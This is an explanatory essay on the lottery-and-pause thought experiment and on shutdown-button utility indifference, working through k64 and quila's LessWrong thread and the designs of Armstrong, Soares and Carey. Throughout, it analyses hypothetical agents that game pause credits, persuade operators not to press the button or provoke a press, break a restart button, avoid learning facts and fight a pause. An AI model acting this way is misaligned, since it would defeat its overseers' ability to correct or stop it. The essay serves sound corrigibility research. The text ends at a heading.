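# Pursuing very unlikely, very high payoffs: the lottery-and-pause thought experiment and expected utility

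## The lottery-and-pause problem and the ideas it uses

The lottery-and-pause problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent can buy a lottery ticket that will almost certainly lose. Before the draw, it arranges to pause itself if the ticket loses, meaning it will stop acting and stay as it is. If the ticket wins, the agent gets the prize and carries on.

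This is a poor plan on most ways of valuing outcomes, because the agent nearly always ends up paused and has lost the price of a ticket. But the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes, might give a paused agent the score it would have had if unpaused. Under this plan the agent stays unpaused only if it wins, so the losing outcomes would seem to get the winner's score too. The plan would then look like a certain win, however small the chance of winning.

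The problem comes from the online forum LessWrong, where a user called k64 asked on 26 September 2024 why a utility function could not give an AI a pause button. The proposed function scores the AI normally while it runs and, once it is paused and inactive, gives it the utility it could have expected if it had not been paused. Another user, quila, answered with a more exact version, in which the paused AI receives the average score of the futures without a pause, as the AI estimated them just before it learned of the pause. This removes the direct reason to fight the button, but it also makes the average depend on the AI's own plans. That raised the question of whether such an AI would buy a lottery ticket and bind itself to pause if it lost. quila thought it would, and added that it would pursue the highest possible score, however improbable. quila also recommended functional decision theory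 as a way to see the point. This theory evaluates a decision procedure's output wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

The agent in the puzzle doesn't have to be an AI. The puzzle relies on a few ideas from decision theory, and on distinguishing quila's last remark from two weaker, similar-sounding claims.

### Utility, policy and commitment

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*,

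EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every outcome o that the act A might have. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given A". The dispute makes no difference to the simple cases here.)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Expected utility therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as on their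 ranking.

Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. His example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Someone who buys the ticket for 9,000 ducats gains 1,000 on average, and a rich man may sensibly buy it at that price when a pauper should not. Both face the same sums and the same odds, so the difference must come from what the ducats are worth to each of them.

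A policy is a plan, fixed in advance, that settles what the agent will do after each thing it might observe. Take a small raffle. A ticket costs 1, wins 50 with probability 0.1, and the agent's work for the rest of the day is worth another 10 provided that it does not pause. (Count everything in units of utility.) An agent that buys a ticket will observe either a win or a loss and can respond to each by carrying on or by pausing, which makes four policies. Two of them matter:

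- *Carry on whatever happens.* The agent ends with 59 after a win and 9 after a loss, so the expected utility is 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 9 = 14.
- *Carry on after a win, pause after a loss.* The agent ends with 59 after a win and −1 after a loss, so the expected utility is 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × (−1) = 5.

Not buying a ticket at all is worth 10. On this ordinary scoring the raffle is a good buy and the pause spoils it.

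Conditional expected utility is the average utility over only those outcomes in which some stated condition holds, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the condition is that the agent has not paused. For an agent that always carries on, this excludes no outcomes, so the average stays at 14. For an agent that pauses after every loss, only the win meets the condition, so the average is 59. The policy with the much lower expected utility therefore has the much higher conditional expected utility, because pausing removes the losses from the average without changing the raffle. Quila's version of the utility function assigns an average of this kind to a paused agent.

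A commitment is an arrangement made before an event that settles what the agent will do afterward, even if the agent would then prefer something else. An agent might need one in the raffle. After losing, it can carry on and end the day with 9, or pause and end with −1. If it scores outcomes in the ordinary way, it will carry on, whatever it planned in the morning, unless something prevents it.

Committing to a choice in advance can leave a person better off. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes a blackmailer who predicts people's behaviour almost perfectly and threatens to publish an embarrassing fact unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he expects payment. If exposure would be as bad for the victim as losing $500, then paying is the better choice once the threat has arrived, and a victim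 who reasons this way loses $100. But the blackmailer will almost certainly not threaten someone who has already committed never to pay, so she loses nothing.

In the blackmail story, the commitment works by changing what the blackmailer does. But a promise about what the agent will do after losing a lottery can't change which number is drawn, so the chance of winning is the same with or without the pause. If the commitment helps the agent at all, it must be through how outcomes are scored.

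### Three claims about long shots

A long shot is an option with a very small probability of a very large payoff and a small loss otherwise. The claim that an agent "would chase tiny chances of huge rewards" can mean any of three things, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

They may mean that the agent pursues the highest-scoring outcome however unlikely it is, a rule decision theorists call maximax. In the version given in *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, the agent chooses the strategy needed for its best possible outcome, and the rule depends only on the order of the payoffs. It ignores probabilities, as well as the distances between payoffs that decided the umbrella case.

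They may instead mean that the agent takes a particular long shot because the probability of the payoff times its size exceeds what the agent gives up. This is just expected utility applied to an unlikely prize, and it can recommend a bet that the agent will almost surely lose. *On expected utility, part 2* defends such bets on the grounds that what happens if one wins is sometimes worth it, as with a career spent on reducing a 1% risk of existential catastrophe. The essay adds that a small probability is just a product of larger conditional probabilities. A one-in-a-million draw could run as two rounds, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Someone who has won the first round and would pay up to 2,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance at 2,000,000 has already accepted most of the reasoning for valuing the original ticket at 2.

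Or they may mean fanaticism, which is a claim about what prizes could exist. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as follows: for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

A lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The agent values the prize in direct proportion to its size, so expected value and expected utility are the same. If the prize is 500,000, the ticket returns 0.5 on average, and subtracting the price gives an expected value of −0.5. If the prize is 2,000,000, the average return is 2 and the expected value is +1.

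| Prize | Expected value of buying | Maximax | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.999998 | buy | decline |
| 500,000 | −0.5 | buy | decline |
| 2,000,000 | +1 | buy | buy |

Someone following maximax buys in every row, because the best outcome of buying is better than the best outcome of not buying. They would still buy if the odds fell to one in a trillion. An expected-utility maximiser buys only when the prize is above 1,000,000, and would need a correspondingly bigger prize if the odds worsened.

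Fanaticism doesn't determine the choice in any of these rows. A fanatic can consistently turn down the 500,000 ticket, and even the 2,000,000 ticket. A fanatic must accept only that some prize would make a one-in-a-million gamble better than a given sure good, and that some prize, perhaps a far larger one, would do the same for a one-in-a-trillion gamble. The fanatic takes the probability as given and then looks for a large enough payoff, whereas someone who follows maximax takes the payoff as given and ignores the probability.

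Expected utility can still lead to fanaticism by small steps. *Tiny probabilities of great value* starts by comparing a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The risky charity saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would pick it. A charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten in expectation, as does one with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷. If utility is proportional to lives saved, without limit, each of these risky charities has higher expected utility than the certain rescue, and the same is true at any smaller probability if the number of lives grows to match.

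That conclusion depends on the words "without limit". Wilkinson points out that an expected-utility maximiser can avoid the fanatical verdict if their utility function is bounded, meaning that it has a finite maximum. If no outcome could be worth more than 500,000 to the ticket buyer, then a one-in-a-million chance of any prize would add at most 0.5 to the sum, and a ticket costing 1 would never be worth buying. So one can maximise expected utility and still reject fanaticism. Accepting fanaticism doesn't require expected value theory either, since Wilkinson argues for it from weaker premises.

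In quila's remark, the paused AI goes for the highest possible score regardless of its probability, as maximax directs. But k64 and quila were discussing an AI that weighs scores by their probabilities, and nobody had proposed building maximax into it. If quila was right, the rule for crediting a paused agent is enough to make an ordinary expected-utility maximiser act like a maximaxer. That behaviour would come from one odd utility function. Expected-utility maximisers do not behave this way in general, as the example of the 500,000 ticket shows.

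### Real tickets, and two open questions

Real lottery tickets can have a negative or a positive expected return. The mathematicians Abrams and Garibaldi (2010) calculated the expected return for several American drawings in *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them*. In March 2007 the Mega Millions lottery announced a jackpot of $390 million, worth about $175 million as a lump sum after tax. A $1 ticket had a chance of about one in 176 million. If a winner never had to share, the jackpot would add roughly $1.00 to the average return on a ticket and the smaller prizes another 16 cents, giving an expected profit. But buyers took about 212 million tickets, so a winner would probably have had to split the jackpot. By Abrams and Garibaldi's formula, this cuts the jackpot's contribution to about 58 cents and makes the expected return −26%. A Lotto Texas drawing a month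 later had a much smaller jackpot, worth about $33.8 million after tax, but its expected return was +30% because the odds were one in 26 million and buyers took only 4.2 million tickets.

Even so, Abrams and Garibaldi would not buy a ticket. They distinguish a good bet, which has a positive expected return, from a good investment, which must also justify its risk. Using portfolio theory, the part of economics that weighs returns against risk, they found that lottery tickets make up a negligible share of the best portfolio even when their returns are favourable. They calculate returns in dollars, so their result is not an objection to maximising expected utility. Bernoulli's pauper could also decline the Texas ticket because the last million dollars of a jackpot would mean less to him than the first.

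With ordinary scoring, the commitment to pause lowers expected utility, from 14 to 5 in the raffle. Whether it can turn a bad ticket into a good one depends on exactly how the utility function scores a paused agent, and perhaps also on which decision theory the agent follows.

Expected utility may not be the right guide when the probabilities are tiny. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, but the encyclopedia's companion entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists unbounded value and aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. One traditional argument for the theory is that maximising expected utility gives good results in the long run. But the agent in the thought experiment buys only one ticket, and even someone who bought a one-in-a-million ticket in each of a million separate draws would have about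 a 37% chance of never winning.

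## Why crediting a paused agent makes it gamble

The simplest way to score a paused agent is to give every pause the same fixed number, but this gives the agent a reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can lower that chance to 0.1 by persuading its operators not to press, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. If a pause scores 2, working normally has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while persuading the operators has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If a pause scores 20 instead, the agent does better to put the same effort into provoking a press.

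Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved this in general for a shutdown button. The agent will take a costly action that makes a press less likely if its shutdown score is below some threshold, and one that makes a press more likely if the score is above some threshold. *Corrigibility* warns that an agent with a very high shutdown score, if it could not press the button itself, might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it. In the example above, the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25 (if provoking a press raises its chance to 0.9). A score of 10, which the agent could get without a press, lies between them, so the agent would take neither action.

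A commenter on k64's question made a similar argument about utility functions that depend only on the external state of the world. The commenter said such a function must give a paused agent the same value whatever happens, or the agent would have a reason to act while paused. If the agent could reach more than that value by running, it would prevent the pause. Otherwise, it would do best to pause itself. k64 had explained that only the normal utility function would depend on the external state alone, and that the full function would also depend on whether the agent was paused and whether it was acting. The commenter thought this made the task almost impossible, but gave too little attention to the case where the two values are equal and the agent gains nothing either way.

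Versions of this two-case argument are still made. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a button alone, try to prevent a press, or press it. The agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its actions and not about whether it tampered with the button. Some natural responses drop that assumption. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk but lets go of it when told to, which Thorstad explains by distinguishing unconditional from conditional preferences.

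k64's proposal takes the route of equality. It tries to make a pause worth exactly as much as carrying on.

### How the chance of a pause drops out

The utility that a paused agent could have expected "if not paused", as k64 put it, can mean two things. In the raffle from the previous section, an agent that loses and pauses might get the score it would have had by carrying on after the same loss, which is 9. Or it might get the average score over all the futures in which it does not pause, including the one where it wins. quila's version uses the second meaning, and weights those futures by the agent's prior just before it learned of the pause. (A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it takes in some piece of evidence.)

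Write u for the normal utility, and hold the agent's policy fixed. Assume for now that the prior dates from the start, before the agent has learned anything. An unpaused world contributes its own u, so the unpaused worlds together contribute P(unpaused) × E[u given unpaused]. Every paused world contributes the same average, E[u given unpaused]. The compensated score of the policy is therefore

P(unpaused) × E[u given unpaused] + P(paused) × E[u given unpaused] = E[u given unpaused],

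because the two probabilities add up to 1. The chance of staying unpaused has cancelled out. What remains is the conditional expected utility, the quantity that rose from 14 to 59 in the raffle when the agent paused after every loss.

quila illustrated this with two actions. Action 1 leads to a pause 99% of the time and averages 10 if no pause comes. Action 2 leads to a pause 5% of the time and averages 5 if no pause comes.

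| | Chance of a pause | Average if unpaused | Score if a pause is worth 0 | Compensated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 5 |

If a pause is worth nothing, action 2 is far better, because action 1 almost always ends with the agent idle. The compensated agent prefers action 1 even though it will nearly always end up paused.

quila noted that this preference alone doesn't make the agent resist pauses or pause itself, and the raffle makes it clear why. Suppose the agent buys a ticket and then tosses a coin to decide whether to pause, whatever the result of the draw. It pauses half the time, but wins and losses drop out of the average in equal proportion, so its compensated score stays at 14. Pausing raises the score only if it happens more often in worlds that are worse than average. (An agent that pauses after wins and losses alike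 has no unpaused worlds left to average, and its score is undefined.)

For the same reason, the agent will want to avoid some pauses. Suppose the agent always carries on by choice, but its operators pause it after half of its wins. It now wins without being paused with probability 0.05 and loses with probability 0.9, so the average over unpaused worlds falls from 14 to (0.05 × 59 + 0.9 × 9) / 0.95, or about 11.6. The agent would give up 2 units to stop its operators from pausing it, since that would leave it with 12. The credit was meant to remove the agent's motive to resist the pause button, but it does so only when pauses are unrelated to how well things are going.

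### Buying the ticket

k64 at first doubted that an agent could gain anything by planning to pause. An agent that maximises expected utility already takes its best action, k64 reasoned, and a pause would be worth the expected result of that same action. But k64 also wondered whether a policy of self-pausing could change the expected result, and offered the lottery as a possible example. (A commenter had raised a similar lottery in 2010 against a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*.)

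quila's answer was that an agent's beliefs about what it will do have to match its policy for choosing what to do. If the agent adopts a policy of pausing after a loss, its prior changes too, and the unpaused worlds in that prior are now the winning ones. The average that k64 treated as given is something the agent can choose.

Each ticket from the previous section costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. We assume that the pause after a loss never fails, and that the agent has no other work to lose, so not buying scores 0 under either method.

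| Prize | Expected utility of buying, normal scoring | Compensated score of buying and pausing after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.999998 | 1 |
| 500,000 | −0.5 | 499,999 |
| 2,000,000 | +1 | 1,999,999 |

The compensated agent buys every ticket, as someone following maximax would. It would also choose between gambles by their best outcomes alone. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of 100, another offers a one-in-a-billion chance of 101, and both pay nothing if they fail. On normal scoring, the first is worth 50 and the second about 0.0000001. If the agent can pause whenever a gamble fails, the compensated scores are 100 and 101, so it takes the second.

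So quila was right that such an agent would go for the highest possible score "regardless of how unlikely it is", provided that the pause works perfectly and the prior dates from before the draw. With the normal utility function, an expected-utility maximiser takes the even chance of 100. The compensated agent also maximises expected utility. It knows it will almost certainly lose and pause, but its utility function gives that outcome the winner's score.

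quila described the extreme plan as pausing in every world except the highest-scoring one. An agent can carry out that plan only as far as it can tell worlds apart, because it has to respond to something it observes or have a device respond for it. The lottery is convenient because the draw sorts the worlds cleanly. After a win, the agent can continue in the same way. If it spends the day on two independent one-in-a-million lotteries and pauses unless it wins both, its compensated score is that of a double win, although the chance of staying unpaused has dropped to one in a trillion.

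These scores don't correspond to any real benefit. If a million such agents each buy a ticket in separate draws, about one wins on average. The rest lose the price of a ticket and do no more work for whoever built them.

### A pause that sometimes fails

Real switches fail, and even a small failure rate makes the plan much worse. The thread does not cover this case, so the calculation below is new. It uses quila's definition and, again, the prior from before the draw.

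Let p be the chance of winning, W the score after a win, L the score after a loss, and e the chance that the agent stays unpaused after a loss. The unpaused worlds are now the wins, with probability p, and the losses in which the pause failed, with probability (1 − p)e. The compensated score is their average:

(pW + (1 − p)eL) / (p + (1 − p)e).

With p = 0.000001, W = 1,000,000 and L = −1, the score depends on e as follows.

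| Chance that the pause fails, e | Compensated score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 |
| 0.001 | about 998 |
| 0.1 | about 9 |
| 1 (the agent never pauses) | 0.000001 |

An agent still gambles when the pause works 99.9% of the time. Losses are so common that the 0.1% of failures leave about a thousand unpaused losers for each winner. In the average, the win then counts as if it had a chance of about one in 1,001, which is far better than the true odds.

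The agent no longer ignores probability, though. With e at 0.001, a one-in-a-billion ticket with the same scores for winning and losing has a compensated score of almost exactly 0, no better than staying at home. The agent will chase a prize however unlikely it is only if the pause fails much less often than the ticket wins. This gives the agent a strong reason to improve its own pause if it can. For the earlier ticket, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the agent's score from about 998 to about 500,000 without changing its chance of winning.

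### Which prior sets the credit

The analysis so far has used the agent's prior from before the draw, but quila's definition uses the prior from just before the agent learns of the pause. This difference can be decisive for the lottery.

Suppose the agent sees that it has lost and then pauses. By then, its prior no longer includes the winning worlds. The only unpaused worlds left are those in which it has lost and the pause fails. Those worlds score −1, so the paused agent also gets −1. The whole plan is worth 0.000001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999999 × (−1) = 0.000001, the same as buying the ticket and carrying on, so pausing no longer makes the gamble more attractive.

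The agent can get round this by having a machine check the ticket and, if the ticket has lost, pause the agent before it hears the result. At the last moment before the pause, the agent's prior still allows for a win, which is the only way to stay unpaused, so the credit goes back up to 1,000,000. With the late prior, then, the plan works only if the pause takes effect before the agent learns the result.

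If the credit for pausing is calculated from the agent's prior at the start, the agent doesn't need to commit in advance to pausing after a loss. Once it has lost, it can carry on and score −1, or pause and receive a credit based on its prospects before the draw. Even if that credit were calculated on the assumption that the agent would carry on after a loss, it would be 0.000001, which is better than −1. So the agent will want to pause.

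quila saw a different difficulty with the late prior. An hour before a pause, the futures without one may be perfectly normal. Just before it, a pause is all but certain, and the futures in which it fails to happen are strange ones. The agent might be living in a simulation, for instance, whose operators step in at the last second. The paused agent's score would then be an average over these freak worlds, which might be much better or much worse than anything it had reason to expect.

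k64 did not think this mattered. If the one remaining unpaused scenario is good, the agent gets a high score for pausing. If it is bad, the agent gets little for pausing, but it would also get little for escaping, so it has no reason to prefer escape. And if it could fight its way to a good future, the paused agent would get the credit for that future too.

That last step has the same gap as before, which quila pointed out. The agent's actions affect which futures are unpaused. Suppose that if the agent stands still, the freak futures score 2, so standing still is worth 2. If it fights, it gets away 1% of the time, and those futures score 20. Fighting is then worth about 20, because the 99% of futures in which the agent loses are credited with the score of those in which it wins. Under either policy, the agent is indifferent to whether the pause succeeds, as k64 said, but it still prefers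 fighting to standing still.

One way to avoid the last moment is to use an older prior. quila considered setting it "10000 updates before" the agent observes the pause, where an update is one revision of the agent's beliefs. This also rewards pausing after bad news. Suppose an agent expects 100 and then learns something that cuts its prospects to 40. For the next 9,999 updates, a pause still brings a credit based on the old expectation of 100. Unless good news makes up for the loss first, the agent will pause before the old prior goes out of date. In the lottery, it could watch the draw, see that it had lost, and pause while the old prior still applied.

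Another possibility is to calculate the credit once, at the start, and fix it so that the agent's later plans can't affect it. In the raffle the credit could be 14, the expected utility of the best policy without a pause. But an agent that has lost the raffle can expect only 9 from carrying on, so it will pause and take the 14. This plan is worth 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 14 = 18.5. In the lottery with a prize of 500,000, the best policy without a pause is not to buy, so the credit is 0. Buying and then pausing after a loss is worth 0.000001 × 499,999, or about 0.5, because the credit makes up for the price of a losing ticket. The agent therefore buys a ticket it should decline. It takes bad bets, but it doesn't pursue the highest score whatever the odds, because it still weighs payoffs by their probability. At odds of one in a billion, the same plan is worth only 0.0005.

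Armstrong gave a small example of the same weakness in the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. An AI has explosives attached to it, and its makers want it not to care whether they go off. It values every outcome at 2, except being blown up without a backup copy, which it values at 0. Its makers add 1 to the value of both explosion outcomes, so an explosion is worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. If there is a 50% chance that it has a backup, an explosion is worth 2 on average, the same as survival. But if the AI then learns that it has no backup, an explosion is worth only 1 and survival is still worth 2, so it is no longer indifferent.

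The obvious fix is to recalculate the credit whenever news arrives, but Armstrong thought this was worse. An agent whose utilities shift with each piece of news can accept a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with, and an AI that improves itself would probably remove the feature. It might also avoid learning certain facts because of how they would affect its scores, much as the lottery agent gains by not seeing the draw. A commenter replied that the rule itself would stay the same, and that a switched-off agent can't make trades. That may answer the worry about trading, but the agent would still have a motive to choose what it learns.

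Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found problems at both dates in a small game between a human and an AI. The AI has a 10% chance of containing an error that reverses the sign of part of its reward, and the human can order a shutdown only if the AI enters a particular state. In one version, the credit for shutting down equals the reward the AI expects once it has reached that state. The AI then loses nothing by shutting down, but it may still do better by avoiding the state. If avoiding it would slightly lower the AI's expected reward, the shutdown button works and the human can secure an expected payoff of 0.9. If avoiding it would slightly raise that reward, perhaps because the AI can use the button's parts for something else, the faulty AI avoids the state, and no set of orders gives the human a positive expected payoff.

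The other version sets the credit equal to the expected reward if the AI avoids shutdown. This makes the AI indifferent to shutdown, and Carey points out that its choice is then often undefined. The human could break the tie, but then the AI would be deferring to the human whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own.

### Waking the agent up

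ProgramCrafter, another user in the 2024 thread, objected that the agent would resist being restarted. While paused, it has the score of an agent that has been working all along. Once it wakes, it gets its normal utility, which would be lower because it did nothing useful while paused. Someone pointed out in reply that an agent has to be running already in order to resist, and by then its score has already changed.

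This rules out resistance at the moment of waking, but the agent can act earlier. quila credits worlds in which the agent *ends up* paused, so a lottery agent that loses, pauses, and is restarted the next morning counts as an unpaused loser. The chance of a restart therefore belongs in e, along with the chance that the switch fails. If the chance of a restart after a loss is one in a thousand, the agent's score is about 998 instead of 1,000,000, so it has a strong reason to break the restart button before the draw.

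ProgramCrafter also objected that the scheme relies on a separate prediction module that the agent cannot manipulate, and that such a module is unlikely. Someone replied by asking whether that objection wouldn't rule out discussing any particular utility function. Even a tamper-proof module would not help in the lottery. It would correctly predict that an agent with this policy stays unpaused only if it wins, and the credit would be based on that prediction.

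## Whether a stricter definition of indifference blocks the gamble

quila's average lets winning worlds set the score of an agent that has lost. Fourteen years earlier, Stuart Armstrong had proposed a correction that keeps the two apart. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, set out to make an AI indifferent to a single chosen event, meaning that it would gain nothing by changing that event's probability. Armstrong wrote the paper as a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and posted a version on LessWrong, where a commenter raised the lottery against it.

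The event comes from the explosives scenario in the previous section. When a person triggers the explosives, a quantum measurement, X, begins. If X is 1, the explosives go off, and if it is 0, they don't. The probability of a 1 is p, which the designers set close to 1. Armstrong wanted the AI to make the same plans whatever p is, so that it would have no reason to spend effort disabling the explosives.

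### The correction

The definition needs a few symbols:

- u is the utility function the AI starts with, and v is the corrected one.
- E is a set of worlds with exactly the same history up to the moment of X. There are many such sets, one for each possible history.
- E1 is the part of E in which X = 1, and E0 is the part in which X = 0.
- U(E1) and U(E0) are the averages of u over those two parts, with each world weighted by its probability. They are conditional expected utilities.

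In worlds where X = 0, and in worlds where X never happens at all, v is the same as u. In worlds where X = 1,

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The correction takes away the average score of the X = 1 worlds with that history and puts the average score of the X = 0 worlds in its place. Suppose that for one history the X = 0 worlds average 40, and that there are two equally likely X = 1 worlds, worth 6 and 2. Their average is 4, so their corrected scores are 6 − 4 + 40 = 42 and 2 − 4 + 40 = 38. These are still 4 apart, but they now average 40, the same as the X = 0 worlds. The whole set is therefore worth

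p × 40 + (1 − p) × 40 = 40,

and p has dropped out.

The chance of a pause dropped out of quila's version in the same way. But Armstrong's cancellation happens separately within each history, so the probability of ending up with one history rather than another stays in the sum, including the probability of losing a lottery before X.

Armstrong first tried a single correction for all worlds, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could end the AI's indifference, as in the earlier case where the AI learned that it had no backup. A separate correction for each world would have prevented this. The makers would add 2 to the value of an explosion without a backup and nothing to the value of one with a backup, so every outcome would be worth 2 whatever the AI learned.

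This is why Armstrong groups worlds by history. Worlds with the same history are identical until X happens, so anything the AI learns before then rules out either all of a group or none of it. The two halves of each remaining group stay equal, and the AI makes the same decisions before X whatever p is.

### Crediting success or crediting the average

The correction is easy to misread as giving a destroyed AI the same score as a successful one. A later critic imagined an AI with an 80% chance of finding a cure for cancer, which would be worth 10. If the AI tried to alarm its operators into blowing it up, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding. The critic assumed that a destroyed AI would also receive 10. Working on the cure would then be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and provoking the operators 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the AI would pretend to be dangerous.

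Armstrong replied that a destroyed AI receives what it would have received if the explosives had failed. In worlds where it could have found a cure, that is 10. In the others, it is 0. The first kind has a probability of 80%, so being destroyed is worth 8 on average, the same as working. Provoking the operators is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8, and the AI gains nothing by it. (Armstrong assumed that whether cancer is curable has nothing to do with whether the operators trigger the explosives or whether the explosives work.)

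The critic accepted this and described the AI as indifferent only to whether an attempt to kill it succeeds, once someone makes the attempt.

quila's definition also credits an average rather than the score of success. The lottery plan gets round this by arranging for every world in the average to be a success.

### The lottery objection

The commenter under Armstrong's LessWrong post argued as follows:

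1. Not playing the lottery is worth 0.
2. Playing loses 1 with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%. It is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0.
3. If the agent commits to dying after a loss, it survives only in worlds where it wins, and those score 99.
4. The agent is indifferent to dying, so the worlds in which it dies also score 99.
5. Playing with the commitment is therefore worth 99, whatever the draw.

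The commenter granted that an agent would have no reason to go through with it after losing, and would need to bind itself beforehand.

The argument goes wrong at step 4. The replies pointed out that an agent that dies after a loss gets the same score as one that survives a loss, so once it has lost, it is indifferent between dying and surviving. But it still doesn't value losing and dying the same as winning and surviving. One reply added that an agent that valued those two outcomes equally wouldn't need a commitment, since it would be glad to die as soon as it lost.

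| Outcome | Probability | Score in the objection | Score with Armstrong's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and survives | 0.01 | 99 | 99 |
| Loses and dies | 0.99 | 99 | −1 |
| **Value of the plan** | | **99** | **0** |

With the right credit, the plan is worth 0 again, the same as not playing. If the win were worth only 50, the plan would be worth 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.49, and the agent would not play, just as with its original utility function.

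### An agent that closes its eyes

The commenter then proposed a more careful plan. At midnight, the agent will find out whether anyone tried to kill it during the day, and if so it will die. The agent is indifferent to this event. The agent builds a helper and tells it to enter a lottery drawn at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the helper must try to kill the agent. If the ticket wins, the helper sends the winnings at 1 a.m. The agent then closes its eyes and ears until midnight.

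Armstrong's post groups together all the worlds that the AI could not tell apart by any observation before X. An agent that observes nothing before midnight can't tell a winning world from a losing one, so on the commenter's reading both belong to the same group. The agent has won in nearly all the worlds in that group where nobody tries to kill it. The agent in a losing world therefore receives the score of a winning one, so the trick still works.

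Suppose the helper fails to make its attempt after one loss in a thousand. The worlds without an attempt are the wins, with probability 0.01, and the losses in which the helper failed, with probability 0.00099. Their average score is

(0.01 × 99 + 0.00099 × (−1)) / (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 90,

so with grouping by observation the whole plan is worth about 90. With grouping by history it is worth 0. The draw took place an hour before midnight, so the winning and losing worlds already have different histories, whether or not the agent has looked. Within the losing group, the worlds without an attempt score −1, and that is what the dead agent gets.

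Armstrong's answer also relied on the choice of X. In the technical report, X is a quantum measurement, and a helper can't make it come out as 1 after a loss and 0 after a win. The helper can only set off the detonator after a loss. X may then come out as 0 or 1, but the ticket has lost in both cases. In the worlds where the ticket wins, X never happens, so those worlds keep their ordinary scores and don't affect the correction. The commenter conceded, blaming the confusion partly on the wording about observations but mostly on not having read carefully.

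So Armstrong's version has two safeguards. Worlds are in the same group only if they have the same history, and X isn't riggable, meaning the agent can't change its probability through its own policy. Either safeguard alone is enough against this lottery. The table gives the plan's value in each case, with a detonator or a helper that fails one time in a thousand.

| | X is a quantum detonator | X is the helper's attempt |
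|---|---|---|
| Worlds grouped by history | 0 | 0 |
| Worlds grouped by observation | 0 | about 90 |

The bottom left entry is 0 because the detonator runs only after losses, so the group has no winners to average with. More generally, Armstrong proved that combining histories into one group does no harm as long as X has the same probability in each. This matters because people are unlikely to be able to sort every possible world by its exact history. Armstrong thought an AI would be much better at the sorting, but that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

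quila's 2024 definition has neither safeguard. Using the agent's prior from just before the pause amounts to grouping by observation, and the agent decides for itself when to pause. That is why the lottery plan failed against it when the agent watched the draw and succeeded when a machine checked the ticket out of sight. With grouping by history, a paused loser in the raffle would get the 9 it could have earned by carrying on. Pausing after every loss would be worth 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 9 = 14, exactly what the agent gets by never pausing.

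### When the pause never fails

Grouping by history leaves U(E0) undefined if the helper never fails. The losing group then contains no worlds without an attempt, so calculating the average means dividing a sum of scores that is zero by a probability that is also zero.

Armstrong warned about this division of zero by zero. If the AI works out before X happens that X can't be 0, it has to correct the scores of possible worlds using the average of impossible ones, which could cause errors, depending on how its designers wrote the code. This is partly why Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss, whose result a clever enough AI might predict. A coin tossed in chaotic surroundings might do. He also prefers a quantum measurement because the probability of its result stays constant.

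The pure lottery-and-pause problem, in which a pause always follows a loss, is a case of this kind. Grouping by observation gives a score only because the group includes winners. A designer who groups by history would have to add a rule for the empty case, such as giving the paused agent what it *would* have earned if it had carried on after the loss. That value depends on a world the agent's policy rules out, so it can't be computed by averaging over the agent's own predictions.

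### Acting as if X will be 0

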